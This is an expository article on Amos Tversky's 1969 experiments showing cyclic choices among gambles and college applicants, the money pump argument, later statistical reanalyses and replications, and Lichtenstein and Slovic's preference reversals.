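# Tversky's 1969 experiments on intransitive choice and attempts to run money pumps on real people

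## Tversky's two experiments of 1969

Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Preferences or choices that run in a circle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, violate this condition and are called cycles. Standard theories of rational choice take transitivity as an axiom, and most theories of how people actually choose also assume it. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) described two experiments in which some people repeatedly chose in cycles, in a direction he had predicted. They chose between small gambles for money in one experiment and between imaginary college applicants in the other. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether these choices reveal cyclic preferences, and about what cycles would imply for the idea that a rational person acts as if maximizing utility.

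### Utility, money pumps and majorities

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the function would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a). Because "greater than" is transitive, u(a) would have to be greater than itself, so no utility function can describe that person's preferences. Conversely, if the set of options is finite or countable, some utility function fits anyone who can compare every pair and whose preference and indifference together are transitive. The stakes of the experiments were high because, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) observe in *Transitivity of Preferences*, giving up transitivity puts the concept of utility itself in doubt, along with nearly every theory that relies on it.

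The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. Starting with x, this person should be willing to pay a little each time to trade x for y, y for z, and z for x, and would end up with x again but less money.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published an early version of the money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited it to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In their example, Mr. S. can become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers each rank to the one just below it because the added prestige matters more to him than $500, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because $1,000 matters more to him than the prestige. His department head then charges him $25 for each of a series of changes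 between the posts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the scheme assumes that money can be added to the options to form new options, and that it is always worth paying some sum to swap to a preferred option, whatever trades came before.

People who face the same pair of options several times often choose x on some occasions and y on others, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed. A single circle of three choices may reflect only this variation, so it doesn't show that an experimenter has found a Mr. S. Tversky therefore defined preference through majorities: a person prefers x to y if P(x over y), the probability of choosing x from the pair, is at least one half. Transitivity applied to these majorities is called weak stochastic transitivity: if P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least one half, then so is P(x over z). Someone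 who chooses x over y 80 percent of the time, y over z 80 percent of the time and x over z 60 percent of the time will sometimes choose in a circle but still satisfies this condition. A person violates it only if the majorities themselves form a circle. Tversky held that inconsistency alone could not explain such a violation, although Regenwetter and colleagues later objected that a changing but always transitive ranking could.

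Several experiments between 1953 and 1962 looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity in preferences and found no significant ones. Tversky thought their design was partly responsible. Most of them presented many options a few times each and counted the triples of options that came out circular. In a full set of paired comparisons among k options, the proportion of circular triples can be at most (k + 1)/(4(k − 2)). This maximum is one half for five options and about 29 percent for 21, and as k grows it approaches one quarter, the proportion expected from random choice. With many options, then, the most circular chooser possible looks almost the same as a random one. Tversky therefore decided to use a few options, many repetitions, and a theory of where a cycle should appear.

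### A sensible rule that goes in a circle

The theory was a decision rule, the lexicographic semiorder. It decides by the most important attribute if the options differ on it by more than a threshold, and otherwise by the next attribute. Tversky's illustration is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer ignores any difference in intelligence up to a threshold ε and then takes the more experienced candidate. Three applicants have these scores:

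| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

The gap in intelligence between x and y is exactly ε, which does not exceed the threshold, so the employer decides on experience and takes x. The gap between y and z is also ε, so the employer takes y for the same reason. The gap between x and z is 2ε, which exceeds the threshold, so the employer decides on intelligence and takes z. The employer therefore prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Each choice has a respectable reason behind it, as each of Mr. S.'s preferences did, but together they form a cycle because the employer ignores each gap of ε and not the two combined.

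Some people may not use such a rule, and those who do may have different thresholds or divide the options into different attributes. Tversky therefore treated each participant as a separate experiment. He wanted to find out whether an experimenter can produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions. He did not try to estimate how transitive people are in general.

### The gambles

The first experiment used five gambles, each with one prize and otherwise nothing.

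| Gamble | Probability of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the list lowers the prize by 25 cents, raises the chance of winning by 1/24, and slightly raises the expected value. Participants saw each gamble on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, on which a spinner would decide the outcome. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, because they would easily see the 25-cent difference but could easily overlook a 15-degree difference in the black area. Between a and e the black areas differ by 60 degrees, so he expected the same people to choose between those two by probability or expected value. Anyone who did both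 would violate transitivity.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. (Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, put the number at 22, but the original report gives 18, as do Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*.) Each student chose three times between the gambles in each neighbouring pair and three times between a and e, and could not declare indifference. Pairs of unrelated gambles were mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. At the end the experimenter picked one trial and the student played the gamble chosen on it, with the outcome as the student's only pay. To qualify for the main experiment, a student had to prefer the gamble with the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and prefer e to a. A student counted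 as preferring a gamble if they chose it at least two times out of three. Eight of the 18 students qualified.

These eight returned for five weekly sessions. In each session they met all ten pairs of the five gambles four times, again among unrelated pairs, so that every pair came up 20 times in all. Subject 1 chose a over b in .75 of the trials, b over c in .85, c over d in .80 and d over e in .85. A utility function that respects these majorities would put a far above e. Yet Subject 1 chose e over a in .85 of the trials. The remaining pairs show how the reversal came about:

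| Distance between the gambles | How often Subject 1 chose the larger prize |
|---|---|
| One step | .75 (a, b), .85 (b, c), .80 (c, d), .85 (d, e) |
| Two steps | .70 (a, c), .65 (b, d), .60 (c, e) |
| Three steps | .45 (a, d), .40 (b, e) |
| Four steps | .15 (a, e) |

Choices of the larger prize fell steadily as the gambles moved further apart, from a majority at two steps to a minority at three. Other participants were just as regular. Subject 6 chose a over b in all 20 trials, and the larger prize in at least .75 of the trials for every other neighbouring pair, but chose e over a in .80 of the trials.

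Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all except Subjects 7 and 8. Every violation was in the predicted direction, whereas random choice should have produced cycles equally often in both directions. For each person, Tversky also calculated how much less probable the data were if weak stochastic transitivity held, setting each probability that violated it to one half. By this test, five people's violations were significant at the .05 level, though later statisticians found an error in the test. The same method rejected the lexicographic semiorder only for Subject 8. This is weak support for the rule, because the version tested fixed the direction of choice only for the four neighbouring pairs and the pair of a and e, and Tversky had screened the participants on those same pairs.

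The 20 repetitions were fresh data, so the screening does not weaken the evidence about any one person. But six out of eight is not an estimate of how common such cycles are, because the ten students who failed the screening never took the main test.

A separate, unscreened group of 36 Harvard undergraduates gives a better idea of how common the effect is and what it depends on. In a single session, they chose between gambles from three sets, seeing each neighbouring pair and each extreme pair three times. The first set was the original, and the second kept its prizes but doubled the steps in probability to 2/24. The third kept the original probabilities but cut the steps in prize from 25 cents to 10, with prizes from $3.70 down to $3.30. Of the 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion on the original set, 6 on the set with wider probability steps and 8 on the set with narrower prize steps.

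Both changes make cycles less likely, because a wedge of 30 degrees is harder to overlook than one of 15, and ten cents is a weaker reason than 25 to accept a smaller chance of winning. Some of these students must have met the criterion by luck. A person who flipped a coin on every trial would favour the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs with probability 5/16 and would favour e over a with probability 1/2, so about 16 percent of such people, or between five and six in 36, would meet the criterion. The six who met it on the set with wider probability steps are no more than luck would produce, but the 13 on the original set are more than twice as many. Such cycles thus appear when the steps are small enough to ignore on one attribute and large enough to matter on the other, and even then most people do not show them in a short session.

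### The college applicants

In the second experiment, thirty-six undergraduates chose which of two hypothetical applicants they would rather admit to college. A bar chart showed each applicant's percentile rank in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, that the other qualities had some value too, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. The employer in the semiorder example starts from similar premises, so the wording may have nudged students toward the employer's rule. The choices had no consequences, unlike those in the gambles experiment.

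In a preliminary session, each student judged all 45 pairs from a list of ten applicants. From one applicant to the next, intellectual ability rose by three points while emotional stability fell by six and social facility by ten. Tversky kept the students who chose the less intellectually able applicant in at least six of the nine neighbouring pairs but the more able one in at least seven of the ten most distant pairs. Fifteen of the 36 students met both criteria. The proportion had been considerably lower in earlier pilot studies, which tested students in groups and used only two attributes.

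He then estimated a threshold for each of the fifteen students. For every possible threshold δ, he counted how often the student chose the profile with lower intellectual ability when the two differed on it by at most δ, added how often the student chose the higher one when they differed by at least δ, and took the δ with the highest total. For one student, whose record he printed in full, the best value was nine points. Each student then received five new profiles spaced to match their threshold. Neighbouring profiles differed in intellectual ability by less than the threshold, profiles two steps apart by exactly the threshold, and profiles three or four steps apart by more.

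About two weeks later, the students chose three times from each of the ten pairs. They picked the less intellectually able applicant in 140 of 180 choices (78 percent) between neighbours on the list, but in only 2 of 45 choices between the two ends. The pattern also appeared in individual students' choices. For eight of the fifteen, the majority choices formed a complete cycle from the first profile to the fifth and back.

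Three repetitions were too few for the statistical test Tversky had used on the gambles, so he counted circular triples instead and compared the count with what each theory predicted after being fitted to each student's choices. Of all triples, 30.7 percent were circular. Weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9 percent, since even a transitive chooser produces some circular triples if the choices are partly random, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2 percent. The observed proportion differed significantly from the first prediction, at the .01 level, but not from the second. Fourteen of the fifteen students had more circular triples than weak stochastic transitivity predicted, and the semiorder's prediction was closer to the observed proportion for eleven of them.

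### What the participants said

After the gambles experiment, one participant said he took the higher payoff when the difference between two gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big, which is almost exactly the semiorder. Asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When the experimenter explained transitivity to the participants, they said they had paid it no special attention but were almost certain their preferences satisfied it.

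None of the students who judged applicants had noticed a cycle either. A few emphatically denied that their choices could form one and asked to see the record. One of them, on seeing it, supposed that he must have made a mistake somewhere. When he heard the semiorder explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably made some decisions that way, but he didn't see that it leads to the kind of cycle he had taken for a mistake.

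The great majority of participants said that people's preferences are transitive and should be. Tversky offered several reasons why they could believe this while choosing intransitively. Students regard transitivity as a principle of logic, so they are reluctant to admit that they violate it. Anyone who notices a cycle in their choices can attribute it to a change of taste between choices. Most decisions outside the laboratory are also made in sequence. A person who has chosen y over x and then z over y usually keeps z and never compares it with x, which may no longer be available.

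### The additive difference model

The semiorder is a crude rule that discards information. Tversky proved that cycles can also arise when people use all the information they have.

He distinguished two ways of comparing options that have several attributes. One can evaluate each option by itself, adding up the subjective values of its attributes, u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ), and then choose the option with the larger total. This is the additive model, and because it gives every option a single number it is always transitive. Or one can go attribute by attribute, ask how large the advantage or disadvantage is on each, and add up the answers. In this additive difference model a person finds x at least as good as y exactly when

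φ₁[u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)] + … + φₙ[uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)] ≥ 0.

The difference function φᵢ gives the weight of a gap on attribute i. It is continuous, increases with the gap, and gives equal weight to advantages and disadvantages of the same size, so φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ). If every difference function is linear, so that doubling a gap doubles its weight, the two methods always give the same choices.

By the theorem, transitivity holds with three or more attributes if and only if every difference function is linear. With two attributes, it holds if and only if the two functions differ at most by a change of units, so that φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t. With one attribute, it always holds.

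Suppose that x and y tie because their advantages and disadvantages cancel, and that y and z tie in the same way. Transitivity then requires x and z to tie as well, and the gap between them on each attribute is the sum of the two earlier gaps. With two attributes, this means that both difference functions must be the same function, φ, when the attributes are measured in suitable units. With three attributes, there can be a tie in which advantages of α and β on two attributes balance a disadvantage of γ on the third, so that φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(γ). Adding the gaps of two such ties must give another tie, so γ depends linearly on α and β. Since γ must equal α when β is zero, and β when α is zero, γ is always α + β. Therefore φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(α + β), and the only continuous functions with that property are straight lines through the origin.

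The three applicants from the semiorder example show that choices can form a cycle even when the employer has no threshold and weighs every point of every score. With ε set to 1, x scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, y scores 3 and 4, and z scores 4 and 2. The employer counts a gap in experience at face value but cubes a gap in intelligence. The employer picks x over y because a 2-point advantage in experience outweighs a 1-point advantage in intelligence, and picks y over z for the same reason. But the employer picks z over x, because z's 2-point advantage in intelligence counts as 8 and outweighs x's 4-point advantage in experience.

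A cycle can therefore arise when large gaps count for more, or less, than their proportionate share on one attribute and not in the same way on another, even if the person neither ignores an attribute nor switches attention between attributes. The semiorder is the extreme case, in which a difference function stays flat up to the threshold and then jumps. Strictly speaking, it lies just outside the model, which requires functions that always increase. Such functions leave no room for a threshold of perception, as Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) point out in *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement*.

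The gradual shift in Subject 1's choices fits the milder account well. Ranyard and colleagues applied a simplified additive difference model to the gambles, in which the strength of preference for the larger prize falls linearly as the gambles get further apart. For Subject 1, the fitted probabilities of choosing the larger prize are .82, .64, .40 and .20 at one, two, three and four steps, and the observed averages are .81, .65, .43 and .15. A threshold that varied from trial to trial could also produce a gradual decline, so the fit does not rule out the semiorder.

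Comparing options one attribute at a time also has advantages. It is easier to judge how much two candidates differ in intelligence than to judge the combined worth of a candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. If one option is slightly better on every attribute, the comparison shows this immediately. Someone choosing between two houses can let a better style cancel a worse location and consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money. The way information is presented also affects how people compare options. Tversky suggested that voters will tend to judge each candidate as a whole if the candidates give separate speeches on all the issues, and issue by issue if they debate one issue at a time. He therefore doubted that people who choose in cycles are necessarily irrational.

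A similar result holds in regret theory, in which people compare two gambles by comparing what they would receive from each in every possible state of the world. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, note that such preferences are transitive only if they coincide with expected utility, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. Regret theorists usually assume that large differences between what people got and what they missed matter disproportionately, and this assumption produces cycles just as a curved difference function does.

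The theorem guarantees that a nonlinear difference function causes a cycle somewhere among all possible options, but it does not identify which options form the cycle. An experimenter who does not know the shape of the functions may therefore search for a long time. Tversky thought this helped to explain why earlier studies had found no cycles, because experimenters without a model to guide their choice of options are unlikely to pick the few that form one.

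## Reanalyses and replications of the gambles experiment

Tversky's conclusion about the gambles rested on a significance test and on the assumption that if a person's majority choices over repeated trials form a cycle, their preferences do too. Later researchers challenged both. They disagree about whether anyone has cyclic preferences, how many people do, and whether the lexicographic semiorder produces them. Evidence on one of these questions often doesn't settle the others.

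### The significance test

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne pointed out in 1985 that the usual test statistic does not follow a chi-square distribution when observed choice frequencies violate weak stochastic transitivity. The condition restricts choice probabilities by inequalities, so when the data violate it, the best-fitting transitive probabilities lie on the boundary of the permitted region. Regenwetter and colleagues report that only one of Tversky's violations remained significant under the distribution Iverson and Falmagne derived. They also found that the correction went largely unnoticed, with fewer than 25 citations compared with over 600 for Tversky's article in 20 years.

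In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson himself reached the opposite conclusion using a Bayesian comparison, which scores each model by the probability it gives the data, averaged over all the choice probabilities the model permits. Tversky's conclusion scored better than the other models they considered. Ranyard and colleagues have since applied a more accurate version of the corrected test. It rejects weak stochastic transitivity for Subjects 1, 3 and 6, whereas Iverson and Falmagne had found only one significant violation. A Bayesian analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober in 2014 found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight subjects.

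The two counts differ because the methods treat borderline cases differently. The significance test compares a person's data with the transitive probabilities that fit them best, which may only just satisfy transitivity. The Bayesian comparison averages over all transitive probabilities, most of which fit these six people's data badly. Under both methods, some of the majority cycles are too pronounced to be due to sampling error.

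### A transitive adviser with a majority cycle

A real majority cycle need not come from cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
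| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

A person might prefer the alumni center to the library on Mondays and Fridays, the library to the coffee shop on Mondays and Wednesdays, and the coffee shop to the alumni center on Wednesdays and Fridays. Her ranking is transitive every day, but each preference holds on two of the three days, so her majority preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785. The majority's preferences can be intransitive even when each voter's ranking is transitive.

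The adviser fits what Regenwetter and colleagues call a mixture model: a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking varies from one choice to the next. P(x over y) is then the total probability of all the rankings that place x above y. The model allows majority cycles but sets a limit on them. Take any single ranking and count 1 if it places x above y, add 1 if it places y above z, and subtract 1 if it places x above z. The result can't exceed 1, because a ranking that earns both points must also place x above z and lose one. Since no ranking exceeds 1, no average over rankings can either:

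P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. For Jim's adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Another student's adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. His majorities are transitive, but his sum is 1.1, so no variation in his location could explain his choices. When people must choose one option from every pair and there are at most five options, the triangle inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that any set of frequencies that satisfies them can come from some mixture of rankings.

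### Tversky's participants and the triangle inequality

Subject 1's choices among gambles a, d and e violate the triangle inequality, since .45 + .85 − .15 = 1.15, which is over the limit of 1. But each frequency comes from only 20 trials, and the standard error of the sum is about .16, so an excess of .15 could easily arise by chance. Five other triangle inequalities fail for Subject 1, none by more than .15. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all 20 inequalities together, the data did not differ significantly from the mixture model (p = .34).

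Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice frequencies outside the limits. The table combines this reanalysis with Ranyard and colleagues' newer test of weak stochastic transitivity.

| Subject | Triangle inequalities broken, out of 20 | p-value for the mixture model | p-value for weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | .34 | .01 |
| 2 | 2 | .59 | .10 |
| 3 | 7 | .01 | .02 |
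| 4 | 2 | .25 | .15 |
| 5 | 1 | .20 | .09 |
| 6 | 5 | .05 | .02 |

Subject 1 has a clear majority cycle that varying rankings could explain. Subject 3 is harder to explain this way, because the frequencies for a, d and e give .60 + 1.00 − .25 = 1.35, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1. Regenwetter and colleagues counted only Subject 3's violation as significant and suggested that it might be a false alarm, since Tversky had screened these eight subjects for apparent cycles. Subject 6 is at the conventional threshold for significance. The 2014 Bayesian analysis, however, found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for Subjects 1, 3 and 6.

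### A replication without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened Illinois undergraduates. The students chose 20 times from every pair in each of three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's, with the prizes adjusted to 2007 dollars and ranging from $22.40 to $28. In another, every gamble had an expected value of $8.80, which should make the trade-offs harder. The prizes in the third were gift certificates for items such as sandwiches, coffees and paperbacks. Students saw other gambles between repetitions of a pair, and at the end each student played one of the gambles they had chosen for real.

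On Tversky's gambles, four students' choice frequencies violated the triangle inequalities, one of them significantly. On the gambles of equal expected value, eight students' frequencies did, again only one significantly. There were no significant violations on the gift certificates. Overall, 36 of the 54 data sets satisfied every inequality, and two significant results in 54 tests are no more than chance would produce. However, both came from the same student, with p below .01 each time, which is harder to attribute to chance.

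To check whether their test could detect violations, the researchers simulated data from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the mixture model's limits. The test rejected the model in 76.6 percent of cases, but that figure is an average over many kinds of violation, some of them extreme. A person whose true probabilities equalled Subject 1's observed frequencies would violate six inequalities and probably still pass the test.

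### Cycles that the triangle inequality misses

Satisfying the triangle inequality doesn't show that a person's preferences are transitive. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an example in which someone chooses between the options in each pair from x, y and z once in each of 100 blocks of trials. In 66 blocks the person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. In the other 34, every choice is reversed. Every block contains a cycle, yet the frequencies give .66 + .66 − .34 = .98, which satisfies the inequality. The frequencies are almost identical to those of Jim's adviser, who never has a cyclic preference.

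Birnbaum concluded that researchers must look at whole patterns of answers within a block. Tversky's data can't be reanalyzed this way because only the overall frequencies survive, but the Illinois students' data can. One of these students made choices much like those of Tversky's participants. On the updated gambles, the student chose a over b in 90% of trials, b over c in 85% and c over d in 80%, but d over a in 80%. The complete cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 repetitions. If the student had varying transitive rankings and answered each pair independently, the probability of the cycle would be at most .316 per repetition. Even at that maximum, the probability of 12 or more appearances would be .008. Birnbaum left open whether the cycle was real, since there are five ways to pick four gambles from five and he had singled out the most striking case.

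Regenwetter and colleagues had conceded that a mixture including cyclic preferences might also fit their data. They preferred the transitive mixture because it is simpler and makes more restrictive predictions. These are reasons to favour it as a working theory, but they cannot establish that cyclic preferences are absent.

### Errors or changing rankings

In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, a person has fixed preferences within a block of trials, which may be cyclic, but sometimes answers against them by random error. To estimate the error rate, the experimenter presents each pair of gambles twice in a block. If a person errs on a pair with probability e, the two answers disagree when exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). So if the two answers differ 32 percent of the time, the error rate is 20 percent. This estimate doesn't depend on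 whether the preferences are transitive.

Repeating the choices within a block helps distinguish real cycles from accidental ones. Suppose someone prefers a to c, c to e and a to e, and errs 20 percent of the time on each pair. An error on only the last pair produces a cycle, with probability .8 × .8 × .2, or about 13 percent. That cycle will appear on both presentations in less than 2 percent of blocks, compared with about 26 percent for someone with the same error rate whose true preferences form the cycle.

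The two approaches also make different assumptions about independence. The significance test for the mixture model assumes that each answer is independent of the person's other answers. In the true-and-error model, a person's preferences stay the same throughout a block, and only the errors are independent. Birnbaum found signs that the Illinois students' answers were not independent. For 15 of the 18 students, two repetitions of the gambles agreed less the further apart they were, which suggests that preferences drifted during the session. If each student had a 50% chance of showing such a decline, the probability of 15 or more doing so would be .004. Birnbaum also reports that in another experiment modelled on Tversky's, a few people followed one transitive order perfectly for at least two blocks and later followed exactly the opposite order for at least two.

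Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, defended the original analysis in *Reply* (2013). They counted how often each student switched between consecutive presentations of the same pair. If choices are independent and the student picks a given gamble with probability θ each time, the expected number of switches over 20 presentations is 38θ(1 − θ). About 3 percent of 540 tests found a significant departure from this number, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. They also showed that two tests Birnbaum had introduced in 2012 had unknown false-alarm rates and gave results that did not recur when the same students chose from the other two sets of gambles.

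They pointed out that the triangle inequality does not require independence. A person whose ranking changes throughout the day but is always transitive will still satisfy it on average. Only the calculation of p-values needs independent answers. But counting switches within one pair does not show how answers to different pairs are related, which is the difference between Jim's adviser and Birnbaum's chooser with a cycle in every block. Even if answers are independent, choice frequencies within the inequality's limits are compatible with cyclic preferences.

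### How many people choose in cycles

Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied the true-and-error model to large, unscreened samples of people who saw each pair of Tversky's gambles twice. They estimated how many people truly had cyclic preferences among gambles a, c and e.

| Participants | Number | Display of probabilities | Estimated share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, original prizes | 417 | Numbers | 5% |
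| Students, prizes 100 times larger | 327 | Numbers | 1% |
| Students | 161 | Discs with numbers | 1.8% |
| Internet recruits | 139 | Discs with numbers | 1.1% |
| Students | 160 | Discs only | 5.8% |
| Internet recruits | 201 | Discs only | 5.8% |

Refining the model so that some people make more errors than others lowers the first estimate to about 3 percent. Most people favoured the gamble with the better chance of winning. Among those who saw only discs, as Tversky's participants had, the data were clearly inconsistent with the hypothesis that nobody had a cycle. So a small minority of people do appear to have cyclic preferences.

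These estimates miss some cycles because they cover only three of the five gambles. Someone who takes the larger prize when gambles are one step apart, and the better chance when they are two or more steps apart, will prefer c to a, e to c and e to a. Those preferences are transitive, but the same person's choices among a, b and c form a cycle. Tversky's screening criterion identifies such people, but it also includes some who merely make errors. Seventeen percent of the students and 27 percent of the internet recruits who saw only discs met the criterion, compared with 36 percent of Tversky's own unscreened group.

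Ranyard and colleagues got a much higher figure by fitting models to each person's choice frequencies. They combined Tversky's data with data from four replications that used real payment and presented each pair at least ten times. For each person, they tested transitive models against two models in which people compare gambles attribute by attribute. One is the simplified additive difference model that fits Subject 1's choices well. In the other, the preference for the larger prize changes abruptly once the gambles are far enough apart, as in a semiorder with random variation.

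In the three replications that tested everyone, the best-supported model had a majority cycle for 4 of 18, 11 of 29 and 16 of 30 people, or 40 percent overall. Some of these people could still resemble Jim's adviser. Counting only those whose best model also breaks the triangle inequality reduces the numbers to 0, 8 and 11, or about 25 percent. The group of 30 comes from a study of brain activity by Kalenscher and colleagues, who classified their participants with their own index. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that no quantitative model of choice justified that index, and reclassified the participants by established criteria.

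The cycles are also predictable, which counts against chance as an explanation. Ranyard and colleagues used a pretest or a separate set of choices to predict who would show a majority cycle. A model with such a cycle had strong support for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show one, but for only 5 of the other 31. The prediction worked poorly for the Illinois students, succeeding for two of six. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor summarize an earlier review by the same research group. It covered six replications and also found many people with predictable violations of weak stochastic transitivity.

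The gap between 6 percent and 25 percent arises partly because the researchers counted different things. Birnbaum and Gutierrez looked for one cycle that the same person repeated in full, whereas Ranyard and colleagues inferred cycles from frequencies across many trials. The second method favours models that make precise predictions, which puts the general mixture model at a disadvantage because it permits any distribution over 120 rankings. A more specific transitive mixture might do better. The way probabilities were displayed cannot explain the whole gap, because the Illinois students also saw discs without numbers and showed few cycles.

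### Whether the semiorder produces the cycles

Birnbaum and Gutierrez also tested the semiorder with pairs of gambles that share a probability. In one choice, a risky gamble paid $7.25 with probability .05 and $1.25 otherwise, while a safer one paid $4.25 with probability .05 and $3.25 otherwise. The other choice had the same prizes, but both probabilities were .95. Because the probabilities are equal within each choice, people who follow a semiorder must decide by the prizes and choose the same way both times. But an estimated 95 percent truly preferred the safer gamble in the first choice, and only 7 percent did in the second. Among the 37 people who met Tversky's criterion for cycles, 26 chose the safer gamble in the first choice and the risky one in the second on both presentations, and none chose the safer gamble all four times.

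One proposed explanation is that the cycles come from a perceptual illusion. If two discs look alike, a person may treat the chances of winning they show as equal and so prefer the larger prize, even while combining probability and prize in the ordinary way. This would explain why cycles were more common when people saw discs without numbers.

Ranyard and colleagues' model comparison is also evidence against the semiorder. Across all five studies, a model with a majority cycle had the strongest support for 41 people. The additive difference model did better than the threshold model for 31 of them and worse for 4, and the comparison was undecided for the other 6. For Tversky's Subject 1, the data were about 140 times more probable under the additive difference model than under the threshold model. Only Subject 5's data clearly favoured the threshold model.

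However, this comparison does not distinguish the additive difference model from the illusion. If people confuse discs less often as the difference between them grows, their preference for the larger prize will also fade gradually. The gambles with shared probabilities are a problem for the additive difference model too, because an attribute on which two options are equal adds nothing to the comparison. To keep the model, one would have to suppose that people compare Tversky's gambles attribute by attribute but evaluate these other gambles differently.

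## Attempts to exploit inconsistent choices for money

Tversky recorded his students' choices but never charged them to trade one gamble for another. Choosing in a cycle cost them very little, because they played only one gamble per session and the expected values of the five gambles differ by at most 37 cents. Later experimenters did take money from inconsistent people, but they exploited conflicts between people's choices and the prices they put on gambles, not cycles of choices.

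### What a pump on Subject 1 would face

Tversky's figures for Subject 1 allow a rough calculation that he did not make himself. Suppose Subject 1 owns gamble a, and a trader offers e in exchange for it, then d for e, c for d, b for c, and finally a for b. If the trades are free, and Subject 1 decides on each one independently and as often in its favour as in the experiment, the probability of accepting all five is

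.85 × .85 × .80 × .85 × .75 ≈ .37.

Someone who flipped a coin at each offer would complete the circle about 3 percent of the time. The trader could do slightly better with Subject 1 by leaving out b and offering a directly for c. Subject 1 would accept that offer with probability .70 and would complete the shorter circle about 40 percent of the time.

The trader earns nothing from free trades, however, and a fee would lower these figures. No one can tell from Tversky's data by how much, because he never asked what anyone would pay to swap. The fees would probably have to be small. With a 7/24 chance of winning, an extra 25 cents of prize is worth only about 7 cents on average, so a ten-cent fee for swapping b for a would cost more than the larger prize adds.

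A trader who could repeat refused offers would eventually get Subject 1 through the full cycle of free trades, after about six offers on average. But this would also work on people without cyclic preferences, such as those the mixture model describes. If someone's transitive ranking places x above y today and y above x tomorrow, a trader can charge this person to swap y for x today and x for y tomorrow, leaving them with the original option and less money. A successful pump therefore would not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences.

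Even if the pump works better in one direction, a person's ranking may be transitive at every moment. Suppose a trader makes each offer to Jim's adviser on a teaching day picked at random. She would accept all three swaps round her majority cycle 8 times in 27, but all three in the opposite direction only once in 27. Making every offer on the same day would distinguish her from someone with intransitive preferences, because her ranking on any one day is transitive and she would refuse at least one swap. When people's rankings may change from one choice to the next, an experimenter has no period in which the ranking is known to stay fixed.

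### Preference reversals

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found an inconsistency that is much easier to produce than Tversky's cycles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. In every pair, a "P bet" offered a high probability of winning a modest amount, and a "$ bet" offered a smaller probability of winning a large one. This is one of their pairs:

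| Bet | If won | If lost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | Gain $4 (probability .99) | Lose $1 (probability .01) | $3.95 |
| $ bet | Gain $16 (probability .33) | Lose $2 (probability .67) | $3.94 |

In a preference reversal, a person chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other. Usually people choose the P bet and put the higher price on the $ bet. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in twelve such pairs and named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They didn't play any of the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic give detailed results for six pairs that had no bets in common, and 127 of the students reversed every time they chose a P bet from those pairs. When 14 other students played the bets for real, they still reversed 56 percent of the time when they chose the P bet.

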